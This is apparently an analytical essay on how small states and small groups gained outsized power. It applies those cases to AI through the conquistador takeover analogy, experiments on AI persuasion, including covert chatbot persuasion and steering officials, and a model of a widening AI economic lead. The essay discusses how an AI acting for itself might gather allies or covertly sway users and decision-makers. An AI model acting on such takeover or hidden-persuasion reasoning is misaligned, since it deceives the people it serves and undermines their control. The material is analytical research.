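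Spain recognised Dutch independence in 1648. The Dutch Republic never dominated Europe, but it held off Spain, France and England by using its capabilities cleverly, as *The Art of Scaling* puts it. In 1672 France, England and two German princes attacked together, and frightened lenders demanded their money. Holland stopped repayments and raised nearly 25 million guilders in forced loans over the next few years. The Dutch also flooded their land to block the French, and allied with Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor.

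In 1688 the Dutch commander, William of Orange, invaded England with more than 400 ships and took the throne, largely to bring England into the struggle against France. This was derivative power, and it had the drawback Long describes. By 1713 Britain was settling the main terms of peace with France without the Dutch, even though the peace conference met in the Dutch city of Utrecht.

Twenty-five years of war had also used up the Republic's credit. Taxes in Holland and Zeeland reached about 30 guilders per person, and in 1715 the central treasury stopped payments for more than nine months. The Dutch were still rich, but they withdrew into what Gelderblom and Jonker call a "really impotent neutrality". French troops overran the country in 1795.

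### Prussia

In 1740 Prussia had about a tenth of France's population but an army half the size of France's, roughly 80,000 men against 160,000. About 3.5 per cent of Prussia's people were under arms, compared with about 0.7 per cent of France's. Each Prussian regiment trained young men from its own recruiting district and sent them home to farm for most of the year, so the state got a large army without losing many harvests. Prussia spent most of its revenue on the army, and the new king, Frederick II, inherited a war chest worth about a year's state income.

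Frederick used both to seize Silesia from Austria, which gave him more than a million new subjects and a prosperous linen industry. In the Seven Years' War (1756–63) he faced Austria, France and Russia, which together had more than ten times as many people as Prussia. Frederick was a skilful general, but he also had British subsidies and was very lucky. The Russian empress died in January 1762, when Prussia was close to defeat, and her successor, who admired Frederick, made peace. Prussia kept Silesia, and other governments began to treat it as a great power.

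In 1806 Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army within weeks and then took about half the kingdom's territory. Prussia's reformers responded by broadening conscription and creating a general staff of selected officers who planned mobilisation and campaigns in peacetime. When Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866, it had about 19 million people to Austria's 35 million. The general staff moved troops to the front on five railway lines while Austria had one, and Prussia won in seven weeks. Italy helped by attacking from the south and tying down part of the Austrian army.

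Four years later the German states mobilised about 1.2 million men in 18 days and beat France. They won through better organisation, but they were not the smaller side, since they now had about as many people as France. In the First World War Germany's skill in planning prolonged the fighting, but it lost to a coalition that had more people and more industry and had copied its general staff.

### Meiji Japan

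When Japan's Meiji government took power in 1868, treaties with foreign powers exempted those powers' citizens from Japanese courts and limited the tariffs Japan could charge. By Maddison's estimates, Japan's income per person was less than a quarter of Britain's.

Japan's Meiji government began by making the country easier to tax and command. In 1871 it replaced more than 250 semi-independent domains with prefectures under central control. In 1873 it introduced conscription and a land tax payable in cash. It used the money to learn from other countries. Many of its leaders spent nearly two years studying institutions and factories in America and Europe. It also hired a few thousand foreign engineers, teachers and officers, and replaced them as soon as it had trained Japanese to do their jobs. Japan invented few of the technologies it used at this stage, and its advantage lay in choosing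 and absorbing them quickly.

Japan defeated China in 1895 and collected an indemnity of roughly four times its government's annual prewar spending. In 1905 it defeated Russia. Much of the strength behind that victory came from abroad. British yards had built all four battleships in the Japanese line at Tsushima, the decisive naval battle. Foreign loans paid for about two-fifths of the war, and Japan's alliance with Britain discouraged France from joining the war on Russia's side. By the time the two sides made peace, Japan was running out of money and trained men, and revolution had broken out in Russia.

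Japan gained international recognition in stages. Britain agreed to give up its separate courts in Japan in 1894, just before Japan's war with China, so legal reform had earned the country some recognition before any victory in that war. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. The Paris peace conference of 1919 rejected its proposal for a racial equality clause, even though Japan attended as one of the victorious great powers.

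The method stopped working when Japan fought a rival that could both outproduce it and cut off its supplies. The United States provided about four-fifths of Japan's oil until it stopped the shipments in 1941, and Japan went to war anyway. Its navy was superb at first, but Japan could not replace its losses nearly as fast as the United States could.

### Singapore

Singapore became independent in 1965, when Malaysia expelled it. It had less than 600 square kilometres of land and no oil, and it bought much of its water from Malaysia. Income per person rose from about $500 that year to about $90,000 in 2024, a large increase even after inflation.

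Singapore's government built an honest, well-paid civil service, required workers to save, and persuaded foreign companies to make goods there for export. These companies got courts they could trust and an efficient port on the main sea route between Europe and East Asia. The port now handles more than 40 million standard containers a year.

Location alone does not explain Singapore's rise. Aden, another former British port on the same route, was among the world's busiest in the 1950s and then declined. Revolution and the long closure of the Suez Canal hurt it, so bad administration was not the only difference between the two ports. A good location can also attract enemies, as it did when Japan captured Singapore from the British in 1942.

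Singapore introduced compulsory military service in 1967 with help from Israeli advisers. Long lists it among the small states that have built armed forces large enough to deny access to bigger neighbours. He also notes that Singapore gains collective power from its central role in ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. American warships use its naval base, and their presence in the region gives it derivative power.

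Singapore has gained mostly safety, wealth and the respect of investors and other governments. It has gained much less power to change what larger states do. Its military trains abroad because Singapore lacks space at home, and in November 2016 customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine of its armoured vehicles on their way back from exercises in Taiwan, which China claims. Singapore had to negotiate for two months to recover them.

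### The conquistadors as precedents

All four states had governments, taxpayers and land before they rose. An AI acting for itself would have none of these, so some writers look instead to small groups that took over large societies. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes three cases from the early 1500s: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. It offers them as counterexamples to the common argument that an AI starting in a single laboratory would need godlike abilities because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

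Cortés landed with about 500 soldiers, and Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200. Their steel, horses and guns helped but did not make them invincible. Many of Cortés's men swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer wins one fight, gains allies, uses them in the next fight, and persuades more people that he is the ruler worth obeying. He puts the share of native allies in Cortés's army at 98 per cent.

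That figure also makes the conquest less surprising. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors defeated empires about 10,000 times their size, but if each Spaniard fought beside 49 allies, the empire was only about 200 times the size of the army. Even that ratio exaggerates the mismatch, because it compares soldiers with a whole population and leaves out the people of the allied cities who fed and supplied them.

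Many historians put more weight on disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population, including the emperor, before Cortés besieged it. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca ruler and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons fought a civil war. A society can lose a far larger share of its strength than of its population in an epidemic, because the dead include people who give orders, gather food and know whom to obey. One objection is that even the loss of nine people in ten would reduce an advantage of 10,000 to one only to 1,000 to one, but this calculation considers only the number of soldiers.

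Disease did not help Albuquerque, but his conquests of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz gave Portugal power over shipping and little over the peoples inland. The large Asian states cared mostly about land and left the sea to the Europeans almost by default, according to Hoopla's summary of *Empires of the Weak* by the political scientist J. C. Sharman.

Sharman disputes the theory of a "military revolution". According to Kinkel (2019) in *Empires of the Weak*, this theory holds that guns and new fortresses forced European rulers to build bigger armies and the bureaucracies to run them, which then let Europe conquer the world. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the overseas expeditions had none of these features. He credits the Europeans' success to local allies and especially to their deference towards strong states. The Portuguese in Macau, for example, paid rent to the Chinese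 authorities.

Kokotajlo can accept most of this, because he counts winning allies among the skills that matter. An episode from 1520 supports him. The governor of Cuba sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched against them with about a third as many, bribed some of Narváez's men, captured Narváez at night, and took over most of his army. Both sides had Spanish weapons and were surrounded by the same local peoples, so this result does point to skill.

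But Cortés's charm would not have won him an army if the Aztecs had had no enemies. The people of Tlaxcala, who had fought the Aztecs for generations, first attacked Cortés and then joined him. Tlaxcala arguably used the Spaniards against the Aztecs as much as the Spaniards used Tlaxcala. In Long's terms, each side was drawing on the other's power. A recruiter needs existing divisions to exploit, though a very skilful one may find or widen some that others would miss.

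The organisation of the conquered society also mattered. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards kept local rulers and reused existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture and no such system to take over, and they stayed largely independent until the nineteenth century. An advanced society might resemble the Aztecs more than the Mapuche, since whoever controlled its payment systems or chain of command could use existing institutions. But it would also have records of earlier takeovers and much faster ways to spread a warning than the Incas had.

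### Failures that drop out of the story

The conquistadors are famous because they won, but Kokotajlo estimates that between six and a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or similar causes. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528, and only four of the 300 men he led inland survived. Kokotajlo adds that the Americas had no other empires on the scale of the Aztecs and Incas, so these parties had nothing comparable to conquer. Europeans also struggled in regions with plenty of targets. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed many men and much money to North Africa and gained little, and Omani forces took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications, according to Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak*.

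The same problem affects the four states, which were chosen because they succeeded. Suppose 40 of 100 small states are well run, and four of those 40 become powerful while none of the other 60 do. Someone who studied only those four would find good organisation in every case, even though a well-run state had only a one in ten chance of becoming powerful.

Czechoslovakia was one of the well-run states that lost. In 1938 it had about 15 million people, a working democracy, border fortifications and one of Europe's largest arms industries. In September it mobilised more than a million men against Germany, which had about five times its population. Its ally France then joined Britain at Munich in agreeing to give Germany the fortified borderlands. The Czechoslovak government surrendered them without fighting, and German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March. Historians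 still dispute whether the country could have held out alone. Its industry survived and was used by Germany, and three of the ten German armoured divisions that attacked France in 1940 relied on Czech-built tanks.

Comparing successes with failures is a better method than collecting either alone. *Featured review: A small states guide to influence in world politics* describes how Long's later book pairs a success with a failure in each of four regions. One pair is Rwanda, a favourite of aid donors, and Zambia, where donors were "running the show". This comparison shows that dependence on aid can lead to quite different results. But an author who already knows how each case ended can still choose pairs that suit the theory.

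### How far organisation stretches resources

Better organisation let these states get several times more from the same resources, but not hundreds of times more. Prussia kept about five times as large a share of its people under arms as France did. When the interest rate Holland paid fell from 12 per cent to 4, the same yearly payment could support three times as much debt. Both gains are limited, because a government cannot conscript more people than it has, and lenders want some return.

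Most of the larger gains in power came from acquiring new resources. Gelderblom reports that Holland's tax revenue rose tenfold between 1580 and 1650, and that this increased its ability to borrow more than the lower interest rate did. Prussia took Silesia, Japan received an indemnity from China, and Singapore attracted foreign factories. Organisation helped these states acquire and use these resources.

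Growth of this kind takes time and alarms other states. The Meiji government needed 37 years to get from its first reforms to victory over Russia. In April 1895, China ceded the Liaodong peninsula to Japan, and six days later Russia, Germany and France told Japan to give it back. Japan could not fight all three, so it complied. It spent most of the Chinese indemnity on its armed forces and took over Russia's lease on the tip of the peninsula after the war of 1904–05.

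## Surveys and experiments: from attraction and persuasion to policy

Small states gained much of their strength from the decisions of others. Lenders had to trust Holland, and Britain had to want an alliance with Japan. A state can sometimes bring about such decisions without threatening or paying anyone. The political scientist Joseph Nye named this ability soft power in 1990 and described it as getting others to want what you want.

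Case histories seldom show how much attraction contributed to an alliance. Surveys can record what people think of a country before their government makes a decision, and researchers can deliberately change people's opinions in experiments, so both methods give better evidence about this kind of influence.

### From an attractive country to a friendly decision

In *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited* (Nye, 2019), a country's soft power rests on its culture, its values and its policies. These assets affect another government only through several steps:

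**assets → attraction → opinion → government decision**

The first step fails if people never encounter the assets or dislike them. Popular culture attracts people more when it comes from a culture fairly similar to their own, according to Nye's *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (2023). Governments also control few of these assets. Nye credits much of America's appeal to Hollywood, Harvard, Microsoft and Michael Jordan. China has spent billions of dollars on international broadcasting and on institutes that teach Chinese abroad, but Nye judged that it lost more soft power through its reaction to the dissident Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Peace Prize than it gained from the Beijing Olympics and the Shanghai Expo.

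People can also like a country's culture and dislike what its government does. Nye noted that American films and music had become more popular in Britain, France and Germany over two decades while support for American policies fell. North Korea's ruler Kim Jong Il enjoyed Hollywood films, but Nye (2021), in *American Soft Power and Smart Power*, thought this was unlikely to affect the country's nuclear weapons programme.

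Leaders can influence foreign public opinion directly by visiting other countries. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush's *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* compared 32,456 people interviewed just before or just after the first day of a foreign leader's visit. The visits raised public approval, especially when the news media reported them. In most cases, visitors from militarily stronger countries had no advantage, which fits Baldwin's view that force is not very fungible.

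Finally, a government may ignore what its people think. Nye argues that a dictator can do this more easily than a leader who answers to voters and a parliament. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops cross the country to invade Iraq. The United States got bases for its war in Afghanistan much more easily from authoritarian Uzbekistan.

Soft power rankings mostly cover the earlier steps. The consultancy Brand Finance asks the public in more than 100 countries how familiar, reputable and influential they find other countries. The Soft Power 30, which the communications firm Portland published from 2015 to 2019, combined polling with counts of things like embassies, tourists and leading universities. A high score in either means a country has attractive assets or a good name. Neither ranking measures whether any government then did what the country wanted, so reading either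 as a ranking of power commits Kitchen's vehicle fallacy.

### Foreign opinion and the Iraq war

*In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) tested the last step, from opinion to decisions, in 58 countries. Gallup International had asked people there whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on their country. The paper scored each country by subtracting the negative share from the positive share. Scores ranged from −0.56 in France and Vietnam to 0.79 in Albania.

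They then looked at three decisions each government made in 2003: whether it sent troops to Iraq, whether it put into force an agreement not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court, and how often it voted with the United States on UN resolutions that Washington considered important. Their statistical model controlled for eleven other characteristics, including alliances, American aid, trade and wealth. The table gives the model's estimates for an otherwise average country with a score one standard deviation below the mean (−0.41) or above it (0.12).

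| Decision in 2003 | Opinion score −0.41 | Opinion score 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending troops to Iraq | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Chance of a court agreement in force | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of UN votes cast with the US | 47.5% | 55.8% |

Goldsmith and Horiuchi attribute the difference to salience, or how much an issue matters to the public. A leader who defies voters on an issue they follow closely may lose office, but few voters learn how their country voted at the UN. Newspapers outside the United States printed about ten times as many articles a month on the Iraq war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the General Assembly.

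The estimated effect on troops is probably too large. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent any, and a model with twelve variables can produce extreme estimates from so few cases. Without the other eleven variables, the same method gives a rise from about 20 per cent to about 57 per cent. Some of that rise may have little to do with public opinion. In November 2002 NATO had invited Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania to join, but it had not yet admitted them. All five had above-median opinion scores and sent troops, but their governments had a strong reason to please Washington whatever their voters thought. The model controlled for NATO membership but counted these five as non-members.

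A comparison of Bulgaria and Turkey is more convincing, because both governments wanted to help the United States. In Bulgaria, 28 per cent of people thought American policy harmed their country, and parliament approved participation by 165 votes to none, with 48 abstentions. In Turkey, where 66 per cent thought so, legislators received hundreds of text messages a day urging them to say no to war. They voted 264 to 250 in favour, but with 19 abstentions this was three votes short of the required majority of those present. Turkey gave up an American offer of $26 billion as a result.

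Spain is a counterexample, because its government sent troops even though its opinion score was −0.37, about the same as Greece's. A new government withdrew them after the 2004 election, so hostile opinion may have effects that appear too late for a study of a single year to detect. Goldsmith and Horiuchi also found no significant evidence that opinion mattered more in democracies, contrary to Nye's argument about dictators, but they had too few countries to settle the question.

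### AI against expert persuaders

States have to rely on films, visits and reputation to change minds abroad, whereas an AI can argue with each person separately. Bostrom's list of six skills includes social manipulation, and researchers have tested open argument more thoroughly than any other part of that skill.

The largest comparison with experts is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. They did not know whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

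| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In a second round, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still fell about four points short of it.

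The AI won mainly through volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive the conversation was, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The AI's advantage is real, but it comes more from producing information quickly than from understanding the listener deeply. It might shrink in speech, which is too slow to deliver 300 words in a second.

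In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People therefore acted on what the AI told them, though they gave up little money by doing so.

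Other experiments also find that AI persuades well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part, but campaigns cannot count on people agreeing to engage.

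### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

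Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users to debate it.

The small effect could mean that covert argument is weak, or that people rarely talk to chatbots about economic policy. If the second explanation is right, the effect could be larger on a finance minister who uses an AI to prepare for meetings. The minister will raise a given policy often, while most citizens may go weeks without mentioning it.

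### From a changed mind to a changed policy

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments mostly measure acceptance. A hypothetical referendum shows how much depends on whether people receive the message and on what happens afterwards.

Suppose a country has 10 million eligible voters, 60 per cent of whom oppose a policy, and turnout is 60 per cent. A campaign's chatbots send a text message to every voter. Assume that:

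- 1.7 per cent of voters reply, the rate that one American campaign reported for its chatbots in 2026, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*.
- Each 100 conversations turn 20 opponents into supporters, roughly the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment.
- The converts vote at the same rate as everyone else.

The chatbots then hold 170,000 conversations and convert 34,000 people, of whom 20,400 vote. Each convert who votes moves a vote from one side to the other, so the gap between the sides changes by 40,800 votes out of 6 million, or about 0.7 percentage points, which would decide only a very close referendum.

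A more persuasive chatbot would not help much. Of every 100 people who reply, 60 are opponents and the chatbots already convert 20, so converting every opponent would only triple the number won over. If every voter replied, the same chatbots would convert about 59 times as many people. Attention is therefore the main constraint, as Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The total cost has fallen by only a quarter to a half, even though the argument itself has become almost free.

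People may also pay less attention as they learn that an AI is contacting them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue. Respondents judged the contact more harshly if it aimed to persuade them, and also if it came from an AI.

A company whose chatbot people already use has no such difficulty. If every voter in the example used its chatbot, even a covert effect of 1 point would convert 100,000 people, about three times as many as the open campaign. But the company would need an enormous market share and would have to hide the scheme from its own staff, its rivals and anyone who compared the chatbot's answers.

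The effects of persuasion fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effects on donations were undetectable after about four and a half months. If conversions in the referendum faded at the same rate, a campaign that finished ten months early would have about 5,000 converts left. The campaign could talk to people again just before the vote, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

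*Counter-persuasion.* The other side can use AI too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. In the referendum, if a rival reached half of the converts and won them back, 17,000 would remain. If both sides rent the same models, the supplier may gain the most influence, since it decides what the models will refuse to argue for.

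Someone who changes their mind may still not vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that led people to act, and filling a conversation with information was less effective at prompting action than at changing opinions. A campaign might therefore need one kind of conversation to win supporters and another to get them to vote.

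*Institutions.* Most policies never go to a referendum. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, so a government that loses support on one can make up for it on others. It may also wait for opinion to recover, and a court or an upper house may block the change. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's results suggest that leaders follow the public mainly on issues it cares about, where minds may be hardest to change. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a Science News article, describes a 2024 experiment in which supporters of Kamala Harris who talked to a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved almost four points out of 100 towards him. The AIs in Hackenburg and colleagues' study moved people about 13 points, on policies that the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue for. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. But in Hackenburg and colleagues'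 study, the AI's lead over humans was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Persuasion may therefore work best on the issues where public opinion influences policy least.

### Persuading people in office

An actor that wants a particular decision can try to persuade the decision-makers directly instead of the public. In the Turkish parliament, three more votes would have changed the outcome. If an AI had talked to 15 members who were not going to vote in favour, and had an independent one in five chance of persuading each, it would have had about a 60 per cent chance of gaining at least three votes. If it had succeeded, its 15 conversations would have achieved more than the 170,000 in the referendum did.

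The one in five chance is the weak point, because it comes from experiments on members of the public. None of these experiments tested officials making official decisions. The participants in the comparison with experts were paid volunteers on a survey website, talking to strangers about policies they had no power to change or about a gift of at most £1. A member of parliament has advisers, answers to a party and voters, and usually knows the issue better. Persuading members one at a time also does little to change the reasons they share for refusing, such as messages from voters.

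Officials may be easier to influence in another way, because an official who asks an AI for advice is already listening, whereas getting strangers' attention was the hardest part of the referendum campaign. The AI could change a decision by choosing which options to list or which risks to mention first, and the official might never notice an argument. The covert experiment is the closest evidence, but its participants were not relying on the chatbot to do their jobs.

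The persuader must also persuade the right people. The United States had persuaded the Turkish cabinet to admit the troops, but the constitution left the final decision to parliament. In Spain, the government's agreement was enough to send troops to Iraq, but not to keep them there after the election. A persuasive AI would need to know who can approve a decision, who can block it and who can reverse it later, which in a democracy usually includes the voters.

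Researchers could test some of this safely by giving working civil servants a realistic but fictional decision, letting some of them consult an AI with a hidden preference, and allowing all of them to talk to colleagues before choosing. Repeating the exercise with committees would show whether discussion filters out the AI's influence or spreads it.

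## Economic models of whether an AI lead lasts

An actor that cannot persuade other governments might instead become so rich that it hardly needs their agreement. Its lead in AI would have to keep growing for this to happen, but rivals have usually caught up with the leaders in earlier technologies.

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when an AI lead would grow instead of shrinking. A country has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself so strongly that, barring a large outside shock, nothing its rival can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter. The name echoes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but the definition concerns how the lead changes over time, so a country that is only slightly ahead can qualify if the gap keeps widening.

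### How the gaps feed one another

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which can differ in the quality of their technology, how widely they use AI, and the hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.1 means the leader is about 10 per cent ahead, and 1 means the leader's level is about 2.7 times the follower's.

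If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, the core of the model is a pair of equations for the technology gap x and the deployment gap z:

yearly change in x = −a·x + β·z

yearly change in z = ρ·x − b·z

The rates a and b describe how fast each gap would close by itself, as the follower copies the leader's technology and the follower's firms adopt AI. (Sytsma writes −a and −b as λx and λz.) The parameter β is the strength of learning by doing, in which wide use of AI produces data and experience that help improve it. The parameter ρ is the strength of the reverse effect, in which firms use AI more as it gets better.

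When a and b are both positive, the gaps grow if

β × ρ > a × b

and shrink if a × b is the larger. To see why, suppose something holds the deployment gap at 1. The technology gap then settles at β/a, where learning just balances copying. A technology gap of that size would support a deployment gap of (β/a) × (ρ/b). If that is more than 1, each trip around the loop leaves the leader further ahead.

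If a is negative, a lead in technology helps the leader pull further ahead, for example because its AI is better at designing the next AI. The gaps then grow for any values of the other quantities that the model allows. Sytsma calls this an intelligence-explosion dynamic.

The table applies the two equations to two of Sytsma's illustrative cases, without the hardware limit. In both cases, the leader starts with a gap of 0.1 in technology and another of 0.1 in deployment. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is their sum, 0.2, so the leader's income per person starts at about 1.2 times the follower's.

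| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rates a and b | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Feedbacks β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| a × b | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| β × ρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Technology gap after five years | 0.04 | 3.3 |
| Leader's income after five years, as a multiple of the follower's | 1.09 | About 750 |

In the flywheel case, copying initially closes the technology gap by 0.02 a year while learning widens it by 0.09. The gap then roughly doubles every year, and because it is measured as a logarithm, each doubling squares the ratio between the two economies. A twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold. No real economy could follow this path for long. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would stop growing at some very large size.

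Hardware limits slow this down. When the leader wants to run more AI than its chips and power stations allow, learning comes only from the AI it can run. By the equations in Sytsma's appendix, the gaps in the flywheel case then double about every four and a half years instead of every year.

A shortage of hardware can also protect the leader, because the leader's higher income pays for more data centres than the follower can afford. The lead grows when β × μ > a × (c − μ), where c is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself and μ is the strength of the link from income to new hardware. Suppose a is 0.1, c is 0.2 and β is 0.5. If μ is 0.01, which corresponds to spending roughly 1 per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.019, so the lead shrinks. If μ is 0.05, or roughly 5 per cent of GDP, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.015,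 so the lead grows even though the follower keeps copying the technology.

### What the simulation found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range | Main basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's effect on itself (−a) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; forecasts of automated AI research |
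| Closing rate of the deployment gap (b) | 0.09 to 0.36 | The spread of smartphones |
| Closing rate of the hardware gap (c) | 0.10 to 0.37 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| Learning by doing (β) and use of better AI (ρ) | 0 to 1 each | Judgement |
| Income's effect on hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP |
| Output of an AI worker relative to a human | 1 to 16 times | Longer hours and guesses about efficiency |

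The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. After 20 simulated years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in about 51 per cent of the runs. That share ranged from 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 per cent with 24 months and fast investment. In about 21 per cent of runs the economies were converging. In the remaining 28 per cent the gap was growing, but the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, so a "decisive" advantage in Sytsma's sense can be modest.

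A 100-fold gap in income per person would be about four times as large as the gap between Britain and Mali today. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the EA Forum. To go from equal incomes to a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

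The overall result depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for the technology gap's effect on itself, because that range determines how many runs have a lead in AI technology that widens itself. Sytsma drew the values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight (roughly 2,500) had a positive value, and in those the gap was bound to grow. Nearly four in five of these runs (1,942) reached 100-fold. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (between 5 and 6 per cent), 80 of them driven by reinvestment in hardware and two by the flywheel.

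Sytsma calculates the upper limit of 0.50 from the speed of AI software progress. AI software has been improving at a rate equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Automated research might make this four times as fast, adding 3 × 1.4. Sytsma assumes that half of this added progress matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after rivals have copied the rest, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. Both fractions are guesses. The result is also the speed at which the gap widens, whereas the model uses that speed divided by the size of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

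### How much a rival could do

Sytsma then took the runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower, and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses product standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

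Strong denial kept the gap below 100-fold in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Strong containment did so in 19 per cent and less than 1 per cent, respectively. Denial that began earlier succeeded in about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion. In Sytsma's blog summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

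Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion better than the runs without one, where force made a large difference. In those runs, at the same fivefold gap, weak denial succeeded in 30 per cent of cases and strong denial in 93 per cent.

The poor results against an intelligence explosion are also partly due to how Sytsma modelled denial. Even the strong version reduces the technology gap's effect on itself by only 0.06, when that effect could be as high as 0.50. A rival that could do more damage to the leader's research, for instance by destroying data centres, would presumably do better.

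### The assumptions that matter most

In the model, AI can do everything human workers do, so a country can add to its workforce by running more copies. If some tasks still required people, each additional AI worker would add less, and the loop between use and improvement would weaken. Sytsma finds in an appendix that this variation changes the timing and size of the divergence without ruling it out.

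The model also assumes that the AI works reliably and stays under its owners' control, so it leaves out loss of control, which CNAS lists among the ways AGI could change the balance of power. It includes only two economies, so no third country can sell chips to the follower or join an alliance against the leader. Apart from the head start, which fades, the values drawn at the start of a run stay the same for 20 years, even if the follower becomes desperate.

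Finally, the leader gets its head start in technology, deployment and hardware all at once, so the simulation does not cover a country that invents the best AI but uses it poorly.

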